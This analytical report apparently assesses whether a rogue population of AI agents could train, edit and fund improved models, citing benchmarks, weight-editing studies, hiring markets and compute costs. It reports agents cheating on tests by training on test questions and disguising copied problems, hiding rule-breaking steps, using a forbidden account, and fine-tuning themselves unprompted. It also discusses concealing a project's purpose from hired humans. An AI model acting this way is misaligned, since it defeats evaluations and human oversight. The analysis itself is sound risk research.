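Opus 4.6, the best agent, tripled the untrained models' overall score, but putting a few worked examples in the prompt, with no training, gave 18.1%, only five points lower than Opus 4.6's result. That five-point lead comes entirely from function calling, in which a model has to write a command to another program in exactly the right form. On four of the other six benchmarks, Opus 4.6's trained models did worse than untrained models given examples. The comparison is not exact, because the two used different prompt formats, but it suggests that the agents mostly taught the models how to format their answers.

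Rank and colleagues interpret the scores similarly. They expect agents to reach about 30% fairly easily, since that mainly requires teaching a model to follow instructions and format its output. Approaching the official versions' scores would probably require distillation from a stronger model, reinforcement learning or new methods.

### Where agents beat the developers

In three cases, a model trained by an agent outscored the developer's own post-trained version. GPT-5.1 Codex Max, an OpenAI coding model, trained Gemma-3-4B to 89% on function calling, while Google's version scored 67%. On the same benchmark, an agent trained SmolLM3-3B to 91%, compared with 84% for the official version. The third difference was small. On graduate-level science questions, where guessing would give 25%, an agent's version of Gemma-3-4B scored 33% and Google's scored 31%.

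The official versions have to hold conversations, write code, work in several languages and refuse harmful requests. The agents' models only had to do well on one test, so they probably lost some of their other abilities. A population might accept that loss because it could load a separate adapter for each job.

The 89% also warrants caution because GPT-5.1 Codex Max was the agent that most consistently broke the benchmark's rules, by training on a file labelled "train" that contained the test questions. Runs caught breaking the rules received the untrained model's score, so the winning run must have passed the check, but Rank and colleagues acknowledge that their checker could miss violations.

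The attempts were cheap. Each task cost up to $30 in chip rental and about $6 in model fees with GLM-5, or about $170 in fees for the full set of 28. Agents could therefore make ten attempts at a narrow skill for about $360 and keep the best result. Results varied enough between runs to make this worthwhile, provided the agents had a reliable test for picking the best one.

Giving one agent more time helped less. After one hour, the average was already 10% to 12%. Opus 4.5 stopped improving after about five hours, and many agents finished long before the deadline. When Rank and colleagues gave agents 20 hours, they often stopped before the tenth hour.

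### Agents running on open weights

A population cut off from closed models would have to rely on agents like GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5, and their results were poor. On six of the seven benchmarks, all except function calling, the models that GLM-5 trained did worse than untrained models given a few examples in the prompt. Agents at this level that needed a model for general use would usually do better to improve the prompt than to train the model.

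Some of the shortfall may come from the scaffold. All the open-weight agents ran in OpenCode, a general-purpose scaffold. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7% in OpenAI's own scaffold and 7.7% in OpenCode. Opus 4.5, however, did equally well in OpenCode and in Anthropic's own scaffold. Epoch AI, which tracks the benchmark's public leaderboard, therefore records the scaffold alongside each score.

The open-weight agents were also improving quickly. GLM-4.7 scored 7.5%, the same as the untrained models, and GLM-5 scored 13.9%. Kimi went from 7.2% to 10.3% in one version. Among closed agents, Opus rose from 17.1% to 23.2% between versions 4.5 and 4.6, three months apart. Stronger open models have come out since, including GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. If open models trail closed ones by about six months in this skill too, the best of them should by now train models about as well as Opus 4.6 did in February.

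Nearly all the agents seem to have been weak at choosing a training method. They all relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, then spent their effort adjusting the data and settings. Only Claude agents tried reinforcement learning, always as a second stage. Sonnet 4.6 used it on a third of its tasks and Opus 4.6 on 3%.

*Agent^2 RL-Bench* (Chen, Yang and colleagues) tests agents specifically on reinforcement learning, using six tasks. In the hardest, the model being trained acts in an environment, and the agent must collect records of the model's attempts and train it on them. The best result was on ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. One agent raised the model's score from 5.97 to 93.28 by training it first on supervised examples, then with reinforcement learning on its own attempts. On DeepSearchQA, which tests web research, the gain was 2.75 points, too small to distinguish from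 noise.

The results depended heavily on which model ran the agent. With the same scaffold, switching models raised the gain on an interactive task from almost nothing to 78 points. Supervised training still gave the best final result on every task except ALFWorld, a household game that suits training from feedback unusually well because it clearly signals when a chore is done. Few of a rogue population's own tasks would give such a clear signal.

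### Agents that cheated

Among the agents that Rank and colleagues added later, their checker flagged 23 cases of test material in the training data, 12 of them from Opus 4.6's 84 runs. Some agents loaded the test questions directly. MiniMax M2.5 took all 448 questions from the science test, repeated them ten times, and wrote in a code comment that the purpose was to overfit. Opus 4.6 copied test problems into a file of supposedly new examples and changed the function names, which made the copying harder to notice.

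Other violations came after hours of failure. Early in one run, GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted that it was not allowed to use an OpenAI account to generate training data. About four and a half hours later, when its models were still producing garbled text, it used one anyway. Rank and colleagues suspect that the rule was no longer in the text the agent could read.

A rogue population would not have to follow such rules, but training on the test would still hurt it, because the agents would adopt a new version that was no better at real work. Scaffold edits that raise the score without improving the agents cause the same problem.

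After repeatedly failing to train Qwen3-1.7B, Kimi K2.5 broke the benchmark's rules by submitting the post-trained version that Qwen's developers had published. This would have been sensible outside the benchmark. A rogue population could use published post-trained models for free, so it would gain from training only where it could improve on them. That is harder than improving a base model, and PostTrainBench did not test it.

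### Editing weights without training

Ordinary training adjusts millions or billions of weights by tiny steps, and nobody has to understand what any of them does. An agent could instead look for the cause of a particular fault and correct it directly. One common edit works on a matrix W, through which a layer of the network writes its output. Suppose the agent finds a direction u, a pattern of numbers inside the model, that is strong when the model is failing and weak when it is not. It can replace W with W − αuuᵀW, where u has length 1 and α is a fraction such as 0.05. For any input x:

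- before the edit, the layer writes uᵀWx along the direction u
- after the edit, it writes (1 − α)uᵀWx, so 5% less if α = 0.05
- its output in every direction at right angles to u stays the same

On 2 November 2026 Rikiya Takehi and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published an experiment in which they gave GPT-6 Astra access to the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model that tended to repeat the same reasoning until it ran out of space. Astra traced the fault to a direction in two layers and changed 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the total, according to the Russian technology report *«Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей»* (2026). The share of answers that hit the limit of 32,768 tokens fell from 93% to 33.1%, and the score on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. Inc. Russia reported that the successful session took about 20.3 hours.

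The edit let the model use knowledge it already had. Its score on following instructions also rose, from 21% to 62.3%, as one would expect if the model had simply begun to finish its answers. The same approach produced no significant improvement in Gemma 3 270M, which rarely gets stuck, because its ordinary mistakes in arithmetic and algebra had no single cause to correct.

Hindustan Times pointed out that Astra was also working on models thousands of times smaller than itself. Fazl Barez, an AI researcher at Oxford who was not involved, told the newspaper that Astra could probably do this only because it had been trained on earlier experiments by people.

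### A model that edited itself

Two weeks later, *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) reported a case closer to what a rogue population would need. The researchers gave Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model, access to its own weights. The model saw its graded answers to practice mathematics problems and could run code, read its own internal states and test an edit to its weights by answering the same problems with and without the edit. The software blocked all ordinary training. Each session allowed 20 runs of the model, and the sessions that produced the largest gains took a few hours on a single chip.

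In the first version of the experiment, the model compared its internal states in 20 answers that had finished and 20 that had run out of tokens. It then weakened the difference between them by 5% at layer 8, using the formula above. Accuracy on 490 new problems rose from 57.2% to 58.3%, a statistically significant but very small gain.

The second version added a check on problems the model could not see, after which the model chose whether to submit its edit. In eight sessions it withdrew five times and submitted three edits:

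| Session | Accuracy on new problems | Gain over the original |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.7% | 0.5 points (not significant) |
| 2 | 61.3% | 4.0 points |
| 8 | 63.8% | 6.6 points |

Fan and colleagues emphasise that the model in use only got better over the eight sessions. But each session started again from the original weights, so the gains did not build on one another. The sequence is also weak evidence of learning, because three independent results would come out in rising order by chance one time in six.

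The best edit raised one setting by the same amount in every layer of a certain type, and fewer answers then ran out of tokens. Answers that reached the test's limit of 16,384 tokens counted as wrong, so giving the unedited model a higher limit might produce some of the same gain. A higher limit would not help where the model was stuck in a loop, as in one case where it repeated the same sentence 549 times.

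Smaller models in the same family could not do it. The 2-billion-parameter version made no edit. The 4-billion version added random noise to its weights, found that it could no longer solve anything, and withdrew the change. The 9-billion version submitted an edit that reduced its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. The ability may appear only above a certain size, in which case agents on household devices would lack it. However, one model at each of four sizes is weak evidence for a threshold.

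In a separate test, Fan and colleagues overwrote eight rows of one matrix with noise, which left the model unable to solve anything. The undamaged model found the faulty matrix and limited its extreme values, which brought accuracy back to 33%, compared with 58.5% before the damage. It also altered 19 healthy matrices as a precaution, and changing only the faulty one would have restored accuracy to 55%. A rogue population would rarely need this skill, since it could replace a damaged copy with a clean one.

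The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) had found no independent replication of the preprint's results as of 26 November. Those results cover one family of models and mostly mathematics.

### How far direct editing might go

*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026), published the same month, tested agents on 42 tasks in reading, repairing, compressing or writing the weights of other networks. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.535 out of 1, and DeepSeek's V4-Flash, an open-weight model, scored 0.215. The strongest agents could write a small game-playing network without ever running the network. When asked to repair a language model, none came close to the results of ordinary training. The Claude models did no better than guessing at telling whether a network had a skill that a fault was hiding or had never had the skill.

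Those scores are lower bounds. Any run that the benchmark's monitoring flags scores zero until a person reviews it. Nobody had reviewed the flagged runs, which included 13 of DeepSeek's 42. The benchmark also restricts trial and error, which a rogue population could use freely.

With more freedom, agents have matched ordinary fine-tuning on small jobs. In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Skianis and Likas (2026) had four frontier models edit weaker models to do a task without examples in the prompt. The edited models were as accurate as models fine-tuned on the same examples, including with LoRA, but performed worse when the wording changed. When the editors could use only the examples provided, only the strongest editor matched fine-tuning.

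In *WeightCode*, Li, Cui and colleagues (2026) had a language model write programs that calculate an edit from a network's weights. The programs could add a second ability to a network that had already been edited, without destroying the first. The same program also worked on separately trained networks, but copying a finished edit to them did not. If this carried over to large language models, a rogue population could keep its editing programs when it moved to a new open-weight model, whereas it would have to retrain its adapters.

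Direct editing would save a population little hardware, since it requires enough to run the model and LoRA requires only a little more. The main advantage of direct editing is that an agent can fix a well-defined fault without collecting thousands of training examples.

### Would agents retrain themselves unprompted?

In all the experiments above, researchers asked the agents to improve a model. In September 2026 the AI security company Irregular reported that an agent running on a Qwen model had fine-tuned that same model without any instruction to do so. Irregular called this "agentic self-modification" (Collins, 2026, *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction*).

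This is some evidence that agents may change their own weights without being told to. It is a single case in a company's test, and an agent may change its model merely because that looks like a step towards finishing its task, without wanting to become more capable. The motive may hardly matter for a population, because one agent that improves itself by fine-tuning can pass the result to the rest.

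The means for such an attempt have existed for some time. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari et al., 2025) describes a system in which a model writes its own training examples and chooses settings for the update, and ordinary fine-tuning then changes its weights. The agent in Irregular's test went further mainly in that nobody had set up the procedure for it.

### Automated researchers inside the laboratories

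The most capable automated trainers run inside the companies that own frontier models. In August 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve the behaviour of an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model. Over about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 ideas and chose a training method that used about 2,400 examples. According to Digital Trends, the method brought the early model much closer to the finished Opus 4.8 on ten behaviour problems. Some methods from the wider project also worked on much larger models than the ones Claude developed them on.

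The problems included deception, excessive agreement with users and privacy violations, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether Sonnet 5 could have made the model more capable. But it shows that a weaker model can run useful training on a stronger one. A rogue population would need to do this if it downloaded a new release and had its old agents adapt it.

Anthropic monitored 1,601 automated research runs and found cheating in 39, or 2.4%. Some agents tried to game the tests, and others hid steps that broke the rules. Anthropic's staff still chose the problems, supplied the models and computing power, and judged the results.

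In an earlier Anthropic project, people again set the problem and agents worked on it. The problem was how a weaker model could supervise a stronger one. According to Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained*, the agents came close to a full solution over more than 800 cumulative hours, while two human researchers made modest progress in about a week.

MiniMax says that its M2.7 model handles 30% to 50% of its reinforcement learning team's workflow, including routine work such as tracking experiments and fixing code, and that researchers step in for critical decisions, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI model MiniMax M2.7 reportedly helped develop itself*. Those decisions are the part of the researchers' work that a rogue AI population would find hardest to replace.

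### From one improvement to a repeated loop

In a compounding loop, agents would train a better version of the model they run on, move to it, and use its greater ability to train the next version. Most of the experiments lacked the first step, because the agents trained a model other than the one they ran on. In PostTrainBench, Opus 4.6 trained models of at most 4 billion parameters, none of which could have replaced it as the agent. Fan and colleagues came closer by having Qwen3.5-27B edit itself. The loop would require the edited model to be better at editing, but they measured whether it was better at mathematics.

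A system called A-Evolve-Training ran four cycles of training on a language model with 30 billion parameters, using the results of each cycle to plan the next, and slightly improved the model's benchmark scores, according to UA.News' *Chinese researchers propose five levels of AI self-improvement*. Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, doubted that such experiments lead towards full self-improvement. He noted that programs that improve through feedback have existed for decades, and that it is far harder to build a system that does its own research, develops its own training and hardware, and tests the results in the real world.

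Bentley is right that feedback alone is nothing new, but a rogue population would need less than he demands, because it could keep using chips and base models made by others. It would, however, have to measure its progress accurately over many rounds. If agents test each new version on 200 problems and the model's true accuracy is 50%, the standard error of one test is √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 200), or 3.5 percentage points. If they try 20 changes that do nothing and keep the version with the highest score, that version will on average score six to seven points above its true accuracy. A population that repeated this every round could record progress each time without improving.

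Agents can reduce this error by comparing versions on the same problems and confirming each winner on new ones, as Fan and colleagues did. Both precautions need new problems with reliable answers, which are scarce for long practical tasks. Any forgetting would also carry over from one round to the next.

Even with honest measurements, each round would have to make an improvement that the developers had not already made. A small edit to stop a model from looping works once, and the next release may not have that fault. Whether later rounds would help as much as earlier ones also depends on how much computing power the agents could use for experiments.

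## What could hired human specialists add?

In the 2026 training experiments, agents wrote working code but often chose poor methods, and some cheated on their own tests. A rogue population with an income could pay people to do what its agents do badly. How much this would help depends on which skills it could buy, what they cost, and whether its agents could tell good work from bad.

### Skills that are for sale

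Grading is probably the easiest skill to hire for. Many of a population's tasks have no automatic check, and people could grade the answers instead. In the earlier example, a model gave right answers 5% of the time and a checker accepted a tenth of the wrong ones, so only 34% of accepted answers were right. If human graders accepted one wrong answer in a hundred, that share would rise to 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.01 × 0.95), or 84%.

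For *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, YeckehZaare (2026) paid three people an average of $37 an hour to classify job advertisements. At that rate, grading 10,000 answers at six minutes each would cost $37,000. Specialists charge more. Mercor, which supplies experts to AI laboratories, said in 2025 that it paid those experts over $85 an hour on average.

Labelling still needs someone to notice mistakes. In YeckehZaare's first round, coders confused work done at a physical place with work that required proof of the worker's location, and they labelled 25.9% of advertisements as requiring such proof. In a second round, with clearer definitions and new coders, the figure was 10.7% of a slightly smaller set.

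Agents could also hire people to work on hardware, since data centres and repair firms sell technicians' time by the hour. Agents that rent their chips would rarely need this, because the owner's staff do the repairs. If they bought chips instead, they would have to trust a stranger with them. A server with eight H100s is worth $200,000 or more, and the agents would struggle to report a theft because they have no legal existence.

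Specialists in large training runs would be harder to hire. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Software handled nearly all of them, and staff had to intervene substantially only three times. Most of the human skill went into building that software and diagnosing the rare faults it couldn't handle. Few engineers have done this work at that scale, and most of them already have well-paid jobs. A population that could afford only small runs would have little need for them.

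### Research judgement and a legal identity

Research judgement is the ability to guess which experiments are worth running, and which results from a small model will hold for a large one. Wrong guesses waste computing power, so this judgement matters most to a team with few chips. Money alone buys only some of it, because the people who have it often also want strong colleagues, a large cluster and credit for their work, and part of what they know is confidential to their employers. Some non-state groups have recruited scientists through shared belief, but agents hiring strangers could not rely on that.

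A legal identity is even harder to buy outright. Leases, bank accounts and large hardware orders require a person or registered company that a court can hold responsible. Agents might pay someone to sign, but that person would legally hold the account or the machines, and could close the account or keep the machines. If the population depended on a single signatory, it would no longer be entirely free of human control.

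### Pay and the price of computing

Experienced freelance machine-learning engineers commonly ask for $50 to $200 an hour. Senior researchers at the leading laboratories can earn over $1 million a year, including shares. The highest offers are much larger. The New York Times reported in 2025 that Meta had offered Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, about $250 million over four years.

Suppose the agents hire five contractors at $100 an hour for six months (26 weeks of 40 hours) and rent chips at $2 an hour.

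| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Five contractors | 5 × 1,040 hours × $100 | $520,000 |
| One senior researcher on $1 million a year | half a year's pay | $500,000 |
| A server with eight H100s | 8 × 4,368 hours × $2 | $70,000 |
| A cluster of 512 H100s | 512 × 4,368 hours × $2 | $4.5 million |

The five contractors cost about as much as 60 chips. With one server, the population would pay seven times as much for them as for computing, and each would have fewer than two chips for experiments. With 512 chips, about the number Prime Intellect used for INTELLECT-3, wages would be roughly a tenth of the bill. At that scale skilled people are well worth their pay, because avoiding one mistake can save weeks of computing.

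On small jobs, the agents' own trial and error is much cheaper than hiring a specialist. Ten attempts at a PostTrainBench task cost about $360, which is less than the price of four hours of one contractor's time. Hiring a good team also wouldn't remove the limits set by computing power. Prime Intellect had a good team, but its INTELLECT-3 model still did worse than a larger open-weight model on most tests.

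### A marketplace for agents

RentAHuman is a website where AI agents can hire people for tasks the agents cannot do themselves. According to Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*, the site opened on 1 February 2026, and workers list their skills and hourly rates and are paid in cryptocurrency. One early offer was $100 to stand in a crowded place with a sign saying an AI had paid for it, The Decoder reported.

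Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, examined 303 listings from the site's first weeks. The median price was $25 per worker. Of the listings, 32.7% came through software connections rather than the ordinary web page. That share is only a rough guide to the number of AI employers, because people can use those connections too, and an agent operating a web browser would look like a person. The closest thing to specialist hiring was a set of seven software and design tasks posted by an account called "Cursor Agent", though Mehta and Deshkumar could not rule out that a person was behind it.

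By the end of May, there was still little evidence of agents employing people through the site. YeckehZaare found 779 genuine tasks, of which requesters had already cancelled 404. Only 72 were labelled as coming from an agent or bot, and those came from 20 display names. One rival marketplace had a single listing and another had none. In Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), the reporter earned nothing. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a review published in September 2026, warns against generalising from one young platform. The site does show that an agent can advertise a task to people through software, but nobody has reported an agent using it to assemble a skilled team.

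### Agents that ran a business

Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up, tests AI agents in real businesses. In spring 2026 it gave Luna, an agent that runs on Anthropic's Claude models, $100,000 and a corporate card to open a shop. The lease cost $7,500 a month, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026).

Luna recruited quickly. The Indian Express' *AI hiring humans?* reported that Luna posted job advertisements within five minutes, using the company's articles of incorporation to prove that the business existed, and later offered jobs to about half the people it spoke to. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) reported that Luna held about 20 interviews of 5 to 15 minutes each and that two people took full-time jobs.

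Managing them went worse. Luna forgot to schedule anyone for the opening but found a worker at the last minute, according to SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026). One employee then came late to 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written a staff handbook with rules on lateness but lost track of it, and formally recorded only six of the late arrivals, according to TechFeed, a Japanese site summarising an article in The Decoder.

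Luna recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to look up its own rules. Even then, it first proposed a formal warning, then changed its mind when a manager at the lab asked what co-founder Lukas Petersson called a leading question, according to the Russian magazine Profile's *ИИ-агент впервые уволил человека*. The shop's balance had fallen from $100,000 to $61,186 in five months.

A café in Stockholm had similar trouble. Its agent, Mona, runs on Google's Gemini and had a budget of about $21,000, according to Fresh Cup's *A Company Gave an AI Agent Free Rein to Run a Cafe*. AP (2026) reported that by May the café had taken more than $5,700 in sales and had less than $5,000 left. According to Andon Labs' own account, quoted in Willison (2026), Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove. It then suggested using a high-speed oven, and the staff pointed out that the eggs would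 probably explode.

These agents could clearly find, interview and hire people for ordinary jobs, but a real company signed the lease, helped with permits, employed the staff and guaranteed their wages. Some of Luna's failures look easy to fix, and a weekly automated reminder of the handbook might have been enough. Its tendency to excuse poor work may be harder to change. In July, for example, it logged "no issue" when another employee opened the shop 91 minutes late.

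### Judging an expert's work

If a contractor reported that a training run had failed, the agents would struggle to tell whether the idea was bad, the contractor had made a mistake, or the run had never happened. This is much harder to check than whether a shop employee is late. The agents would be hiring specialists because they lacked the knowledge to answer such questions.

A larger team is also more likely to include a hiring mistake. Suppose half the applicants can do the job, and the agent's interview passes all of those and 40% of the others. The share of competent hires is then 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.2), or about 71%. The chance that all five members of a team are competent is 0.714⁵, or about 19%.

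Dishonest contractors would be another problem. In Project Vend, Andon Labs and Anthropic had a Claude agent run a small shop in Anthropic's offices, and staff talked it into selling goods at a loss. A later version made more money, but Anthropic still found it worryingly naive about contracts and impostors, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes an agent that a customer asked to include trust and business scores in every message, and which then seemed to prioritize those scores over profit. That agent is more than a year old, but a contractor could try the same tactic with progress reports.

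Agents could protect themselves by paying for results they can check, such as a higher score on test questions the contractor has never seen. They could also give two people the same job and compare the results, as YeckehZaare did with labels. The two coders gave exactly the same 0-to-5 score to 81.8% of the listings, and a third person settled the disagreements. Duplicating work would expose careless labelling and some invented results, but it would double the wages. It would not help much with research judgement, because two contractors can competently carry out the same bad plan.

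If the agents hired one experienced researcher to choose and supervise the others, they would need to judge only one person. But that person would have a good view of the whole project and a great deal of power over it.

### Splitting the work into pieces

Agents that wanted to hide a project's purpose might give each contractor a harmless-looking part of it. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* notes that marketplaces would need filters that can recognise dangerous combinations of such tasks. But dividing research this way makes it less productive. If the person preparing the data notices thousands of duplicates but never talks to the person running the training, neither will work out why the model has begun to repeat itself.

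Five colleagues can compare notes in ten different pairs. If each talks only to the agent, there are just five links, and every useful connection depends on the agent. It might do better than a human manager in the same position, because it can read all the code and pass messages at any hour, but it would still have to recognise which details of one person's work matter to another.

A rogue population might have less reason to split its work among specialists than a group building a weapon would. Many companies fine-tune open-weight models, and the job looks the same whoever is paying, so only the client's identity would be suspicious.

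### Clients whom nobody meets

Many freelancers never meet their clients, so they could work for an AI without knowing it. Some of Luna's applicants did not realise that they were talking to an AI, and Mehta and Deshkumar found that workers on RentAHuman had no reliable way to tell. Employers can also be deceived about who their remote workers are, sometimes for long periods. In July 2025 a US court sentenced Christina Chapman, of Arizona, to eight and a half years in prison for helping North Korean workers obtain remote jobs under stolen identities. The scheme affected 309 American companies and brought in more than $17 million.

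The comparison with the North Korean workers is weaker evidence than it may seem. They were people, had human helpers inside the United States, and joined companies whose managers could set tasks and review results. A rogue AI population would have to manage the work itself.

Many freelance platforms use identity checks, which were a weak point for the models in RepliBench, and this would limit whom a rogue AI population could hire. Employment law is another obstacle. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a US court let rejected applicants bring a collective claim over AI screening tools, according to *From Hire to Fire*. Fortune (2025) reported that a Californian bill of 2025 would have required human oversight of promotion, discipline and dismissal, though the governor vetoed it that October. Agents with no legal existence might ignore such rules, but the platforms and payment companies they relied on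 could not. The agents also could not sue a contractor who took the money and left.

Each new hire is one more person who might work out who the client is and report it. If each of five contractors independently had a 10% chance of doing so within six months, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%.

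## Could it pay for and run its own pretraining?

Contractors are of little use to a population that can't pay for the computing their work requires. That bill is highest for pretraining, and three formulas give a reasonable first estimate of it:

- training FLOP = 6 × active parameters × training tokens
- chip-hours = training FLOP ÷ (FLOP per second achieved on each chip × 3,600)
- cost = chip-hours × rental price per hour

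Only active parameters count toward training compute, so a mixture-of-experts model costs much less to train than a dense model of the same total size. Chips run well below their peak speed in training because they spend part of the time waiting for data. For an H100 in a well-run project, 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second is a fair assumption.

### From DeepSeek-V3 to Grok 4

DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model from December 2024, is the best-known example of cheap pretraining. It has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active. DeepSeek trained it on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with slower links between chips. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the chip-hours and assumes a price of $2 an hour:

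- training: 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion tokens = 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP
- reported chip-hours, including post-training: 2.79 million
- cost: 2.79 million × $2 = $5.6 million

At 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, the formula predicts 2.3 million chip-hours, somewhat less than the 2.66 million DeepSeek reported for pretraining alone. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) got about 2.5 million with its own version of the calculation, and concluded that DeepSeek had followed the usual relation between a model's size and its cost.

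A frontier run is far larger. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the most of any known model. With the same assumed speed and a price of $2.50 an hour:

- chip-hours: 5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) = 347 million
- cost: 347 million × $2.50 = about $870 million

Epoch AI's estimate is lower, at 246 million H100-hours and $490 million. It assumes about $2 per H100-hour, and its total hours imply that each chip averaged 5.6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, much faster than DeepSeek's chips. Epoch warns that the estimate rests on vague public statements from xAI. The two estimates put the run's cost at roughly 90 to 150 times that of DeepSeek-V3's run. At the slower speed of DeepSeek's chips, finishing the run in 90 days would take about 160,000 H100s.

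Grok 4 is also more than a year old. Epoch found that the computing used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If the largest training run grew at that rate for one year after Grok 4, it would cost nearly $5 billion on H100s at current prices, though newer chips might lower the cost.

### The price of a chip-hour

H100s cost more to rent than they did a year ago. According to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), an index of completed rentals stood at $2.74 an hour in mid-October 2026, while the median advertised price was $3.53. At $2.74, DeepSeek's run would cost $7.6 million and Grok 4's about $950 million by the formula. A server with eight H100s would cost $526 a day, up from $384 at $2 an hour.

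A population saving up for pretraining could not count on the price of renting chips to fall. Old chips normally get cheaper, but rents for the H100, which dates from 2022, have risen as companies that can't get newer chips rent old ones instead. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that the price of a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Ornn, a platform for trading computing power, recorded a 22% rise in the month to 7 September, as 정 (2026) reported in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*.

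### What the final run leaves out

DeepSeek's $5.6 million covers only the charge for chips in the successful run. It excludes salaries and, according to the company's report, earlier research and trial runs. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares three companies' total spending on computing for research and development with the estimated cost of the final runs behind their released models.

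| Company | Period | R&D computing | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

If DeepSeek's share was between those of MiniMax and Z.ai, the computing behind V3 cost $25 million to $45 million in all. This range is rough because the estimates have wide margins of error.

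Agents copying published methods might need fewer experiments. For this reason, Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax fits this idea but Z.ai does not, so they call the evidence inconclusive. Agents could also save on data, because Hugging Face offers FineWeb, a cleaned collection of about 15 trillion tokens of web text, as a free download.

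Mistakes would use up some of these savings. DeepSeek reported that it never had to return to an earlier saved version during training, but a less experienced team might have to. In PostTrainBench, Claude Opus 4.5 lost nearly six hours when its first fine-tuning run timed out. That wasted a few dollars on one rented chip, but the same delay on 2,048 H100s would waste about $34,000. A data flaw that went unnoticed for two weeks on that cluster would waste nearly $1.9 million.

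### A small company's attempt

Arcee AI, a San Francisco company with about 30 staff, released Trinity Large in January 2026. The model has 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active, and Arcee pretrained it on 17 trillion tokens, according to the newsletter Interconnects. The run used 2,048 of Nvidia's newer B300 chips for 33 days.

Accounts of the cost differ. VentureBeat reported that Arcee committed $20 million, nearly half of all the money it had raised, to this one run. Lockwood, who keeps technical notes on large training projects, says the $20 million covered four models over six months, including salaries, data and storage. Lockwood's account fits chip rental prices better. The run took 1.6 million chip-hours, and B300s rented for $4.55 an hour in late 2025, so the chips would have cost about $7.4 million, or 37% of the $20 million. By late November 2026 the price had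 risen to $7.19 an hour, according to The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*, so the chips for the same run would now cost $11.7 million.

Trinity Large took far more chip time than the formula predicts. The next table shows the speed each model's developers achieved, calculated as training FLOP divided by reported chip-hours. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) provides the figures for Apertus, a Swiss public project.

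| Model | Training FLOP by the formula | Reported chip-hours | FLOP per second per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.66 million (H800) | 3.4 × 10¹⁴ |
| Apertus-70B | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | about 6 million (H200) | 2.9 × 10¹⁴ |
| Trinity Large | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.6 million (B300) | 2.3 × 10¹⁴ |

Arcee had the fastest chips but the lowest speed. This probably has to do with the model's design, because chips spend more of their time moving data when they train a model with few active parameters. But less experienced teams should generally expect to pay more than the formula suggests.

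The resulting model was respectable but some way behind the frontier. Arcee AI's *Trinity-Large-Preview* compares the first version with Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model released nine months earlier. Trinity scored higher on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition (24.0% against 19.3%) and lower on the science questions of GPQA Diamond (63.3% against 69.8%). Leading closed models were already above 90% on GPQA Diamond, and GLM-4.5-Air, which anyone could download, had scored 82% on AIME 2025. The preview was at a disadvantage because Arcee had not yet trained it to reason at length; a reasoning version followed. Even so, a skilled company had spent millions of dollars on pretraining and still needed substantial post-training to compete with models that were already free to download.

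### What agents could earn by lawful work

Tests of paid work give some idea of what agents could sell. OpenAI's SWE-Lancer benchmark (2025) consists of 1,488 real freelance programming tasks that had paid $1 million in total. The best model tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, completed tasks worth about $400,000. The Remote Labor Index, which Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety published in October 2025, covers design, architecture, video and other fields. Its 240 projects were worth over $140,000, and the best agent completed 2.5% of them to a standard a client would accept.

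Both results are at least a year old, and current agents probably do much better. But the tests leave out finding clients, winning the work and collecting payment. A client can also buy access to a frontier model directly, which limits what a population running a weaker one could charge.

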